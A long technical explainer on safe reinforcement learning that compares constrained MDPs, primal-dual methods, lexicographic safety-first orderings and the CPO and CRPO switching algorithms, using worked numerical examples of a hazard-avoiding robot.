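# Switching between reward maximisation and safety recovery in reinforcement learning

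## Background: learning a policy under a safety limit

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which counts unwanted events such as collisions, and sets a limit on it. Some methods switch between the two numbers. They train the agent to increase the reward while the cost is within its limit, and only to reduce the cost when it is over. This gives safety strict, or lexicographic, priority. The amount of protection depends on what the limit covers and how far a single training step can change the agent's behaviour.

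### A robot among hazards

One example is a small simulated robot on a flat floor, with one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Driving towards a marked goal earns reward, and when the robot arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else. Circular hazard zones are scattered across the floor, and each time step the robot spends inside one adds a cost of 1. The zones don't block the robot, so the shortest route to the goal can run through them. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the layout changes at random.

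This task, called Goal, comes from Safety Gym. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym as a common test for safe learning. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and enlarged the suite, with more robots, tasks in which a walking robot must keep to a speed limit, and a library of 16 algorithms for comparison.

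A policy, written π, is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each state the robot may be in. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … and a stream of costs c₀, c₁, c₂, …, and the theory sums up each stream in one number:

J_r(π) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

J_c(π) = the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …

J_r is the return and J_c the expected cost. The discount factor γ lies just below 1 and makes later events count for less. With γ = 0.99, a step in a hazard zone 100 steps from now counts 0.37. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is then the problem

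maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost limit. There may be several costs, each with its own limit, and a policy that keeps to all of them is feasible.

Ray and colleagues object to combining reward and safety into one number by subtracting a penalty for each hazard step, because nobody can work out beforehand which penalty produces which level of safety. Too small a penalty leaves the robot unsafe, and too large a one may stop it from learning anything. Safety requirements also tend to have a saturation point, beyond which fewer hazard steps no longer make the system usefully safer, and a limit expresses that point directly.

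The usual limit on these benchmarks is 25, which Ray and colleagues chose for their experiments and Ji and colleagues kept. The environments themselves don't set a limit. This limit applies to the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode, so the robot may spend 2.5% of its time in hazard zones. The same behaviour has a discounted cost of only about 2.5 when γ = 0.99, so interpreting a limit requires knowing which sum it applies to.

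Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept a positive limit for costs such as battery use or wear, but not where any cost means a catastrophe. In their view, a limit of 25 turns part of the problem statement into a tuning parameter. When they gave existing algorithms a limit of 15 instead of 0, the algorithms became much less safe on the easier tasks with little gain in reward. On the harder tasks, they earned modestly more reward but were clearly less safe.

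### How one update changes a policy

In current methods the policy is usually a neural network with parameters θ. During training, the robot runs the current policy to collect a batch of experience, the algorithm changes θ a little, and the cycle repeats. For the simple robot above, Ray and colleagues used batches of 30,000 steps, which is 30 episodes per update.

The algorithm estimates the advantage of each action in the batch, meaning how much more return follows from taking that action in that state than from letting the policy choose. The cost advantage is defined the same way, with cost in place of return. Suppose the robot is at the edge of a hazard zone and turns away. The detour may have a reward advantage of −0.2, because the goal is now further off, and a cost advantage of −5, because it avoids five steps inside the zone. A policy gradient update raises the probability of actions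 with a positive reward advantage and lowers that of the others by moving the parameters θ along the gradient of J_r, the direction in which the return rises fastest. Moving θ against the gradient of J_c lowers the expected cost instead, and an update that does only this is a recovery step.

The batch, however, contains only states visited by the policy that collected it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) starts from an exact formula for the change in return between this old policy and a new one. The change equals the average advantage of the new policy's actions, taken over the states that the new policy visits, divided by 1 − γ. The algorithm averages over the old policy's states instead. This does little harm when the two policies are close, but the possible error grows as they move apart.

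Trust region methods therefore cap the distance between the old and new policies, which matters because one bad update can ruin a neural network policy. They maximise the estimated gain while keeping the average KL divergence between the two policies at or below a small number δ. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities for the same action, and it is zero when the policies agree. With δ = 0.01, one update could take a policy from turning left half the time to turning left about 57% of the time.

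The natural gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much small changes in the parameters alter the action probabilities. It points in the direction that increases return the most for a given small KL divergence.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, adds the cost limit to the trust region problem. They prove that the expected cost after such an update is at most

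d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where that average is most extreme. Smaller steps overshoot less, then, but as a number the bound is very loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 it permits an excess of 1,400 times ε.

Experiments give a better idea of the overshoot. On the easier version of the Goal task, Ji and colleagues measured about 48 cost units per episode for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that ignores cost. CPO kept 78% of PPO's reward and reduced the cost to about 27, slightly over the limit. In an older benchmark by Ray and colleagues, CPO exceeded the limit on almost every task, which they attributed to approximation errors.

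### Three meanings of "safe"

Most results on these benchmarks concern the expected cost of the final policy, which does not show how that cost is spread across episodes. For example, over forty episodes, one robot might clip hazards for 25 steps in each episode, while another drives 39 clean episodes and spends all 1,000 steps of the remaining one inside a hazard zone. Both average 25 steps per episode, so both are feasible under the CMDP.

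Real runs show the same pattern in a less extreme form. On a harder Goal task with more hazards, the policies that Wagner and colleagues trained had an average cost of 18, well below 25. Since 68% of episodes had zero cost, the other 32% must have averaged about 56. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counted episodes directly and found that, with a limit of 25 on the easier task, only 26% of CPO's episodes in the last fifth of training stayed within it. CPO also had frequent and sustained violations in those experiments, so this figure reflects both a few bad episodes hidden by a good average and failure to meet the limit on average.

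A much stronger requirement is that no episode contains a violation. Wagner and colleagues express this as a zero probability that the cost is ever positive. Since costs cannot be negative, this is the same as requiring an expected cost of zero. Other requirements fall in between, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sets out seven common forms. One of them, the chance constraint, caps the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step.

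The probability of at least one unsafe step is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. In a CMDP, a limit of d = 0.01 on the undiscounted count therefore guarantees that at most 1% of episodes contain a violation. A limit of 25 gives no useful bound, since no probability exceeds 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the argument to discounted costs, with an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. A low violation probability does not guarantee a low expected cost. If episodes last 1,000 steps, a robot that spends one episode in 200 entirely inside a hazard zone has a violation probability of 0.5% but an expected cost of 5, which is 500 times a limit of 0.01.

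Safety also matters during training, because a robot may run hundreds of unsafe policies before it learns a safe one. Wagner and colleagues set this problem aside because they assume that training happens in simulation, where accidents harm nobody. That assumption fails when training happens in the real world. OpenAI made safety during learning the main aim in its *Safety Gym* announcement (2019), giving the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having them.

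The safety limit may apply to an average or to every run. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires J_c ≤ d for every policy that the agent executes, but notes that single episodes may still exceed d. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires the constraints to hold with probability 1, including during training.

Cost regret measures how far training goes over the limit. For a single cost, *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) defines it as the sum of max(0, J_c(π_k) − d) over all policies π_k used in training. A policy below the limit adds nothing to the sum and does not offset an earlier excess. Ray and colleagues preferred the cost rate, the total cost in training divided by the total number of steps, because it counts every unsafe event.

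The choice between cost rate and cost regret matters a great deal for methods that switch. Suppose training alternates between policies with a cost of 50 and policies with a cost of 0. The cost rate is 0.025, the same as for a steady cost of 25. After 100 updates, the cost regret is 1,250 for the alternating run and zero for the steady one. Ray and colleagues acknowledge this weakness of the cost rate, which is their measure.

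### The primal-dual method

The main alternative to switching keeps reward and cost in every update and adjusts the exchange rate between them. A primal-dual, or Lagrangian, method maximises J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), where λ ≥ 0 is the multiplier. In practice the policy update uses the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage. After each batch the multiplier changes too:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(Ĵ_c − d)),

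where Ĵ_c is the measured cost and α a step size. With α = 0.01 and d = 25, a measured cost of 35 raises λ by 0.1, and a cost of 15 lowers it by as much, though never below zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violation.

The multiplier λ keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the limit, so it may be too high by the time the cost has come down, making the policy overly cautious until λ falls again. A controller that also responds to the current excess and its rate of change dampens these swings, though *CSPO* (2026) points out that it adds more settings to tune. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the instability as a widely recognised problem. If the limit is zero, λ can never decrease, because the measured cost can never fall below the limit.

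The Lagrangian version of PPO is nonetheless a serious competitor. Across the 18 tasks of Ray and colleagues, it cut the average excess over the limit to 2.6% of ordinary PPO's, compared with 59% for CPO. However, it kept only 24% of PPO's return, while CPO kept 78%.

### Between updates or between actions

An algorithm can switch between reward and safety at two different points. SteinGate, the method of Chemingui and colleagues, switches between training updates, using the costs of recent episodes to decide whether the next update serves reward or safety. It doesn't switch during an episode. If the robot's new policy leads it into hazard zones, the robot will keep entering them until the batch is complete, which can take up to 30 episodes with batches of 30,000 steps.

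The other place is between actions within an episode. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, describe a safety layer that replaces each action the policy proposes with the nearest one that a learned model predicts to be safe. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns the remaining episode budget into a threshold for the next action, because a budget for the whole episode does not make any single action safe. A separate recovery policy can also take over near danger. All of these can act before the robot enters the zone, but only if the danger is predicted in time. A switch between updates needs no such prediction because it uses costs the robot has already incurred.

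## Ranking safety strictly above reward

Methods that switch between cost and reward rely on a ranking in which safety comes first. The strictest ranking of this kind is the lexicographic order, which works the way a dictionary sorts words: the first letter at which two words differ settles their order, and later letters don't matter. For policies, the letters are the entries of a value vector. With one cost and one reward, the vector is

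v(π) = (−J_c(π), J_r(π)),

where the minus sign makes larger values better in both entries. Policy π ranks above policy π′ if its expected cost is lower, by however little, or if the two costs are equal and its return is higher. With more objectives, such as collisions, then speeding, then progress, the comparison reaches an entry only when all earlier entries are exactly equal.

### Three policies for one robot

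Suppose that training in the hazard field has produced three policies with these expected totals per episode:

| Policy | Cost | Return |
|---|---|---|
| A: barely moves | 0 | 1 |
| B: detours around most hazards | 5 | 10 |
| C: drives almost straight to the goal | 30 | 12 |

Under strict priority, A is the best choice. B earns nine more units of return, but its cost of 5 ranks it below A regardless of return. Under a CMDP with a cost limit of 25, B is the best choice, since C exceeds the limit and B earns more than A.

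A weighted sum, return minus w times cost, can rank any of them first, depending on w. C scores 12 − 30w, B scores 10 − 5w and A scores 1, so C ranks first for weights below 0.08, B between 0.08 and 1.8, and A above 1.8. A large enough weight therefore gives the same choice as strict priority here, but the weight needed depends on the policies available. If B had a cost of 0.005 instead of 5, the weight would have to exceed 1,800.

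The robot could also choose at random at the start of each episode, running C 80% of the time and B the rest. The expected cost is then exactly 25 and the expected return 11.6, the highest that any mixture of the three can reach within the limit. No weight makes this mixture the only top scorer. At w = 0.08, B, C and all their mixtures score 9.6, and at every other weight the mixture scores below the better of B and C. The multiplier λ of a primal-dual method has the same role as w, so it would have to settle at a value where the policy update favours neither B nor C. Strict priority rules out the mixture, because any share of B or C raises the expected cost above zero.

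### Thresholds and slack

Exact ties in cost are rare, so under a strict ranking, returns seldom affect the choice of policy. Gabor, Kalmar and Szepesvari (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a secondary criterion is useful only if the main one has several optimal solutions, and they create such ties with a threshold. In their example, a hungry donkey stands between two plates of food, and while it eats from one, somebody may steal the other. They cap the value of food at the amount the donkey needs to survive. All policies that keep the donkey alive then tie, and are ranked by the number of stolen plates.

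For the robot, the same technique replaces J_c with the larger of J_c and d. With d = 25, A and B both count as 25 and C as 30, so return decides between A and B. This thresholded order has the same optimum as the CMDP when a feasible policy exists, and it still ranks policies when none does. With d = 3 and only B and C to choose from, the CMDP has no solution, but the thresholded order puts B first because its cost is lower.

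However, the cap makes learning harder. Standard methods rely on the Bellman equation, which computes a state's value from the immediate reward and the value of the next state, but the capped total does not generally satisfy a natural equation of this form. Gabor and colleagues therefore apply the cap at every step, which undervalues policies with variable outcomes. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to twice the food the donkey needs or to none. On average it provides enough, but the step-by-step cap reduces the better outcome to the bare requirement, so the action's estimated value is only about half the requirement. Gabor and colleagues warn that this approximation can lose the optimal solutions of the original problem. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) attributes the lack of guarantees in earlier lexicographic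 methods to the same failure of the Bellman equation, and adds that some of these methods never reach the goal state.

Another way to loosen the order is to add slack, which allows the first objective to fall short of its best attainable value by up to a fixed amount σ. The planner then optimises the second objective over the policies that remain. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) applies slack to a car that can drive itself only on main roads. When the driver is alert, travel time comes first, with a slack of ten seconds, so the planner may choose a slightly slower route that lets the car drive itself more. When the driver is tired, avoiding manual driving comes first.

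Wray and colleagues' planning algorithm finds the best values for the first objective, discards every action that falls too far short of them, and optimises the second objective over the rest. A total slack of σ allows each action a shortfall of only (1 − γ)σ, because the shortfalls add up. If every action uses its full allowance x, the total loss is x + γx + γ²x + … = x/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a slack of 5 leaves 0.05 per action. This per-action limit guarantees the total slack even in the worst case, and they note that a designer can relax it in practice.

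When the order is the same in every state, the algorithm converges as value iteration does, because each round shrinks the error to at most γ times its previous size. If the order changes from state to state, as it does for the driver, the proof needs the further assumption that the group of states with the largest error settles first and then stays fixed. On road maps of ten American cities, the algorithm took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as a weighted sum on the same processor.

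Slack and a threshold can give different answers because slack is added to the lowest cost among the available policies. In the robot example, a slack of 25 allows costs up to 25 and selects B. Without A, the lowest cost is 5, so the same slack allows costs up to 30 and selects C. Removing A makes the robot less safe, even though A would not have been chosen. A threshold of 25 selects B in both cases, so a threshold is better when the acceptable level of harm is set externally, for instance by a regulator. Slack suits problems where nobody knows beforehand what level is attainable.

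### Learning a strict ranking from experience

Wray and colleagues' planning algorithm requires the transition probabilities as input. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) develops two families of algorithms that learn from experience instead.

One family of methods learns action values, which estimate each action's long-run return separately for each objective. The agent keeps the actions whose value for the first objective is within a set tolerance, the slack, of the best, then filters these by the second objective, and so on. Suppose that, at the edge of a hazard zone, the expected future cost is 0 for turning away, 0.5 for slowing down and 5 for driving on. A slack of 1 leaves turning away and slowing down, and the agent chooses the one with the higher estimated reward.

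Convergence to a lexicographically optimal policy requires finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, and either discounting or episodes that are certain to end. The agent must keep trying every action in every state. The learning steps must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite, as with 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The slack must be smaller than any real difference between action values, but still positive, because two noisy estimates almost never tie. Nobody knows that difference before learning, so in practice the slack has to be tuned. If it is too large, the agent can give up some safety for reward.

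The other family uses policy gradients. It maximises the return while using a multiplier to keep the expected cost within a set slack of the lowest cost found. This is a primal-dual method whose cost limit is a moving estimate of the best attainable cost instead of a fixed d. All objectives train together, but their step sizes differ so much that the safety objective has almost converged before the reward objective changes much. The guarantee is weaker for a neural network policy than for tables of action values, because gradient steps may end in a local optimum.

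Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, object that such constrained methods still trade the objectives off against each other during training. Their own method learns the highest-priority task first, without restrictions. In each state, the actions within a small margin of the best for that task form its indifference space, and the next task may learn only inside this space. They write the combined action value as

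Q(s, a) = ln c(s, a) + Q₂(s, a),

where Q₂ is the value for the lower-priority task and c is 1 for permitted actions and 0 for all others. Since ln 1 = 0 and ln 0 = −∞, permitted actions keep their ordinary value and forbidden ones get probability zero. The method thereby turns a ranked problem into one with a single reward, at the price of allowing that reward to be minus infinity. The convergence proof covers finite sets of actions, and robots with continuous controls need an approximation. The method also allows separate training of the tasks before their combination, so a robot can reuse an old obstacle-avoidance skill under a new task.

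### What strict priority assumes about preferences

The choice between a weighted sum and a strict order is also a question about which preferences are reasonable. Ordinary expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, considers preferences between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, start from its four axioms:

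- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

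Someone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of a single number. Strict priority requires dropping the continuity axiom. Hausner proved in 1954 that, under the other three, preferences still follow expected utility, but the utilities are vectors compared lexicographically.

The theorem leaves open how many entries the vector has. Shakerinava and colleagues obtain exactly two from an axiom they call Safety First. The axiom assumes a catastrophic outcome so bad that any lottery with a positive chance of it is worse than every safe lottery. This contradicts continuity. Let p and q be safe lotteries, with p better than q, and consider mixtures of p with the catastrophe. The mixture is better than q when the chance of catastrophe is zero and worse than q when the chance is positive, so no mixture is exactly as good as q. The resulting rule ranks lotteries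 first by their probability of safety and, if that is equal, by their expected utility given safety.

To apply this to behaviour over time, they add a memorylessness axiom, under which past events do not affect preferences about the future unless they end the process. The utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ then takes the form

u(e, τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ),

where r(e) is a vector of rewards and Γ(e) is a matrix that takes the place of the discount factor. The matrix has zeros above its diagonal, which prevents reward from feeding back into the safety entry. A strict order without a threshold therefore keeps the step-by-step recursion that a threshold breaks. In a finite problem with discounting, it also guarantees a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state.

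A CMDP offers no such guarantee. Its best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute this to CMDPs violating independence as well as continuity. For example, B ranks above C with a limit of 25. Independence then requires B to rank at least as high as a mixture of 20% B and 80% C, because the mixture only replaces B with the lower-ranked C 80% of the time. But the mixture stays within the limit and returns 11.6, more than B's 10, so it ranks higher.

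The main argument against dropping continuity is that real choices almost always involve some chance of catastrophe. Every car journey carries some risk of death, so a person with Safety First preferences would never drive if staying at home were even slightly safer. Wray and colleagues similarly object that a strict order is often too rigid because it rules out accepting a minimal risk for a large saving. Shakerinava and colleagues concede that objectives that can never be traded off could be uncommon in practice, and that a single reward may suffice in a known, fixed environment.

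*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) examines whether a penalty within a single reward can keep an agent from choosing forbidden actions when it has finitely many actions to choose from. If the agent can assign any value to an action, no finite penalty works in every case. If all values lie between −M and M, a fixed penalty works in every case exactly when it exceeds 2M.

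Balogh illustrates the unbounded case with a small simulated world in which an agent either brings water to a thirsty person for a reward of 3 or carries on with its own task. With a penalty of 10 for neglecting the person, neglect earns the agent a higher net reward once the task is worth more than 13. A penalty of 1,000 raises that threshold to 1,003. The case for giving up continuity is therefore strongest where the scale of future rewards is unknown. In a benchmark with known bounds on both reward and cost, a strict order mostly saves the designer from working out a sufficient weight.

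### A ranking of policies or a rule for updates

Strict priority for safety can apply to the training objective or to the choice of each update, and the two lead to different policies. A lexicographic objective selects the policy with the highest return among those with the lowest attainable cost, which is policy A. A hard switch, such as the algorithm CRPO, uses each update to improve either reward or safety alone, depending on the estimated cost.

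If training starts at A, where the cost is 0, every update is a reward update until the cost passes the limit of 25. If it starts at C, where the cost is 30, recovery steps bring the cost down to the limit and then reward updates take over. From either start, the hard switch steers training towards the constrained optimum near the limit rather than towards A, with a return of 11.6 if the network can represent the right mixture of behaviour. Safety ranks strictly above reward only during recovery steps, when no gain in return can justify a higher cost. Below the limit, the updates ignore cost. Other update rules apply the ranking within a single update, as LPPG-RL does by projecting gradients.

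The two aims coincide when the limit equals the lowest attainable cost. Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate this with an agent travelling to a target past an unsafe region. With either a limit of zero or a lexicographic objective, the agent goes around the region, whereas a limit above zero allows a shorter path through it.

*LexiSafe* shows how easily the two meanings are confused. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed it for offline learning, where the agent trains on a stored dataset and does not act in the world until training ends. They describe it as enforcing a strict hierarchy, with one phase for safety and another for reward, but their formal definition lets the reward phase choose any policy whose cost is within the limit. On the three policies above, the safety phase would find A and the reward phase would then replace it with B. They also describe solving a CMDP as equivalent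 to solving a sequence of lexicographic problems, while Skalse and colleagues treat constrained and lexicographic optimisation as different problems. The equivalence holds for a thresholded order but not for the plain one.

Both phases train the same network to imitate actions from the dataset, giving more weight to the better ones. In the safety phase, an action with cost advantage A_c gets the weight exp(−β_c·A_c), where β_c sets how strongly the weight depends on A_c. With β_c = 1, as in most of the experiments, an action that adds 2 to the expected future cost gets 0.14 times the weight of one that adds nothing. In the reward phase, the weight becomes exp(β_r·A_r − λA_c), where A_r is the reward advantage and λ is a primal-dual multiplier. Without the λ term, the second phase could undo what the network learned in the first.

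The published algorithm runs both phases in every training iteration, first a recovery step and then a primal-dual step for reward. It does not check that the cost is within the limit before the reward step, so only the multiplier makes that step account for the limit. This is much less strict than a hard switch.

The theory also doesn't bound the cost of the policy that comes out of the reward phase, which is the one a user would deploy. One theorem bounds the expected cost of the policy from the safety phase by the limit plus an error that shrinks with the square root of the dataset size. Another bounds how much return the policy from the reward phase loses compared with the optimum. The errors in both bounds are large because they grow with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 40,000 at the discount factor of 0.995 used in the experiments. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be loose for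 deep networks and that the bounds rely on a dataset with good coverage of safe behaviour.

A version for several costs also ranks the safety costs against each other. In a simulated driving task with crashes ranked above speeding, the crash cost fell first, then the speeding cost, and the reward rose last. When Yang and colleagues swapped the ranking of the two costs, the speeding cost fell before the crash cost. They also tried a weighted sum in which a crash counted 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 times as much as speeding, but none of these weights reliably kept the costs within their limits. In a finite problem with exact values, some finite weight would be enough, so the failure may well come from learning with badly scaled rewards on limited data. The comparison used only one driving environment, so it is unclear how general the failure is.

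Yang and colleagues tested the single-cost version of LexiSafe on 12 simulated robot tasks, five with speed limits and seven in which robots run or circle within boundaries. They trained it with five random seeds per task and evaluated 250 episodes. They divided cost by the limit, so that anything below 1 is feasible, and scaled reward so that typical scores lie between 0 and 1. LexiSafe's average cost was below 1 on every task. Of the five competing methods, only LSPC-O, which trains separate models for safety and reward, and FISOR, which treats safety as a hard constraint, also achieved this.

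| Method | Speed-limit tasks: reward | Speed-limit tasks: cost | Run and circle tasks: reward | Run and circle tasks: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| LSPC-O | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| FISOR | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

By the CMDP standard, LexiSafe ranks first because all three methods are within the cost limit and it has the highest reward. Ranking the same averages lexicographically reverses the order. FISOR ranks first because it has the lowest cost in both groups of tasks, followed by LSPC-O and then LexiSafe. On the speed-limit tasks, LexiSafe used more than four times as much of the cost allowance as LSPC-O for a gain of 0.02 in reward. On the other tasks, it used about twice as much for a gain of 0.07.

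## How the hard switch works

CPO, the trust region method of Achiam and colleagues, normally uses each update to increase reward while keeping cost within the limit. It drops the reward objective only when no such update exists. CRPO, the hard switch published four years later, uses each update either to increase reward or to reduce cost.

### The recovery step in CPO

At each update, CPO replaces the return and the expected cost with straight-line approximations around the current parameters θₖ. Let Δ be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of the return and b the gradient of the expected cost. Let c = J_c(πₖ) − d be the current policy's excess over the limit, which is negative if the policy is below it. CPO then solves

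maximise gᵀΔ subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ,

where H is the Fisher information matrix and gᵀΔ is the predicted gain in return. The condition containing c keeps the predicted cost within the limit, and the condition containing δ keeps the new policy inside the trust region.

These conditions can contradict each other, because the trust region caps how much one update can lower the cost. The largest predicted reduction is √(2δs), where s = bᵀH⁻¹b measures how sensitive the cost is to small changes in the policy. If c is larger than this, the problem has no solution. With δ = 0.01 and s = 200, for instance, one update can lower the cost by 2. A policy that is 3 over the limit cannot get back in one update, so CPO takes the recovery step

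θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − √(2δ/s) · H⁻¹b.

This step follows the natural gradient of the cost downhill to the edge of the trust region, which achieves the full reduction of 2. It does not use the reward gradient g.

A policy that is only 1.5 over the limit still gets an ordinary update. Moving 75% of the permitted distance in the recovery direction removes the excess. The policy can also move up to 66% of the permitted distance at right angles to the recovery direction (since 0.75² + 0.66² ≈ 1), which leaves the predicted cost unchanged and may raise the return. CPO takes pure cost steps only when one update cannot repair the violation, although Wagner and colleagues describe it as taking them when constraints are violated. When the policy is below the limit, CPO also rejects any reward step that it predicts will exceed the limit.

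CPO uses recovery as a fallback for approximation errors. In its exact theory, a feasible starting policy guarantees that every later update has a solution, because keeping the current policy already satisfies both the safety constraint and the limit on step size. The steps this theory permits are too small to be useful, so the practical algorithm takes larger ones. It also relies on linear estimates from sampled data, and can therefore produce a policy well over the safety limit. To reduce this risk, it shortens a proposed step until the sampled estimates meet the constraints.

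Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin by including in the cost a learned prediction of whether the robot would soon enter an unsafe state. This made up for almost all of the remaining error in their tests. On the more complex robots, a standard way of estimating cost advantages made the estimate of the cost gradient b much too large, which led to unsafe steps. An inflated gradient makes a small change in the policy seem enough to remove an excess. It also inflates s, which can delay the recovery step.

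In one task, simulated robots earned reward for running around a large circle but incurred a cost for leaving a narrow strip across it. CPO brought the cost close to its limit and held it there, while a primal-dual method with the same trust region often overshot or undershot it. With a four-legged robot, the primal-dual method stayed roughly within the limit until about iteration 350. The robot then learned to run, and its cost rose too quickly for the multiplier to adjust.

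### The switch in CRPO

Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, made the choice between reward and cost the whole algorithm. The name stands for constraint-rectified policy optimisation. Each update goes through the following steps:

1. Estimate the action values of the current policy, separately for the reward and for each cost.
2. Average each cost's action values over the starting states and the policy's own actions. The result, Ĵᵢ, estimates the expected total of cost i and requires no new experience.
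3. Compare each Ĵᵢ with dᵢ + η, where dᵢ is the limit for that cost and η is the tolerance.
4. If every cost passes, record the current policy and take one step to increase the return.
5. If any cost fails, choose one that does and take one step to reduce it, without recording the policy.

After the last update, the algorithm outputs one of the recorded policies, chosen uniformly at random. All of them have passed the test, because the algorithm records each policy before changing it. The policy produced by a reward step is not tested until the next round, when the algorithm checks whether the step went too far.

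A program can make the same random choice without storing every recorded network, which would take a lot of memory. It keeps a single copy, and the nth policy to pass the test replaces that copy with probability 1/n.

The steps can come from almost any standard learning method. OmniSafe (2023), an open-source library, implements CRPO by adding one if-statement to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the trust region method without a cost limit. When the measured episode cost is at most the limit plus the tolerance, the code passes the reward advantage to TRPO. Otherwise it passes the cost advantage with its sign reversed, so that the same maximising routine reduces cost. The code also counts both kinds of update, which is enough to calculate the recovery share.

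CRPO builds on cooperative stochastic approximation, a switching method that Lan and Zhou proposed in 2016. They designed it for convex problems, in which any local optimum is also global, with a single constraint. CRPO also handles nonconvex problems and multiple constraints.

When several costs are over their limits, the algorithm may choose any of them to reduce. The convergence proof holds whichever it chooses, but the choice can matter in practice. Suppose a robot's collision cost is 10 against a limit of 5, and its speeding cost is 60 against a limit of 50. The algorithm would reduce speeding if it chose the largest excess, which is 10, but it would reduce collisions if it chose the largest excess relative to the limit, since they are at twice theirs. A designer could also fix an order, such as collisions before speeding.

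A recovery step updates the policy to reduce one cost, without accounting for the reward or the other costs. For example, a robot that learns to cross hazard zones faster spends fewer steps inside them, but it may break a speed limit it had been keeping. CRPO then has to correct the speeding in a later update, which may in turn affect how long the robot spends in hazard zones.

### An example with one parameter

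A problem with a single parameter x shows how the iterates behave near the limit. Let the return be x and the expected cost 10x, with a limit of 5. The best feasible policy is x = 0.5. Let the tolerance be 0.5, so that the switch fires when the cost exceeds 5.5, and let every update move x by 0.2. Starting from x = 0, training proceeds as follows:

| Update | x | Cost | Type of update | Next x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
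| 1 | 0 | 0 | reward | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 | reward | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 4 | reward | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 6 | recovery | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 4 | reward | 0.6 |

From then on x alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 and never reaches 0.5. In 100 updates, the algorithm takes 49 recovery steps and records 51 policies, all feasible: one at 0, one at 0.2 and 49 at 0.4. A random choice among them has an expected return of 0.39, about a fifth below the optimum.

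The last iterate, however, is 0.4 after 100 updates, which is feasible, and 0.6 after 101, which has a cost of 6 and is above the limit. After long training, the final policy will therefore violate the limit at half of the possible stopping points. The agent also has to run the unsafe policies during training. The 49 policies at 0.6 each exceed the limit by 1, so the cost regret is 49.

All the recorded policies in this example are feasible only because the steps are large. With a step of 0.04, x rises to 0.52, where the cost is 5.2. This exceeds the limit by less than the tolerance, so the algorithm records the policy and takes another reward step to 0.56. The cost is now 5.6, so the algorithm switches to reducing the cost and x returns to 0.52. Both values of x violate the limit, and the algorithm records the policy at 0.52 each time the cycle repeats. In effect, the algorithm enforces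 a limit of d + η, so a designer who needs the cost to stay below d must set the limit lower to allow for the tolerance.

The example also assumes that reward and recovery steps are equally long, much as in TRPO, where the trust region sets the step length. In the version of CRPO that Xu and colleagues analyse mathematically, step length depends on the size of the estimated values, so changing the units of cost changes the length of a recovery step. If x moved by 0.2 times the gradient, a reward step would still be 0.2, but a recovery step would be 2, because the cost rises ten times as fast as the return. One recovery step would take x from 0.6 to −1.4, and ten reward steps would follow before the next recovery step. Recovery steps would fall from about half of all steps to one in eleven, but each would reduce the return far more.

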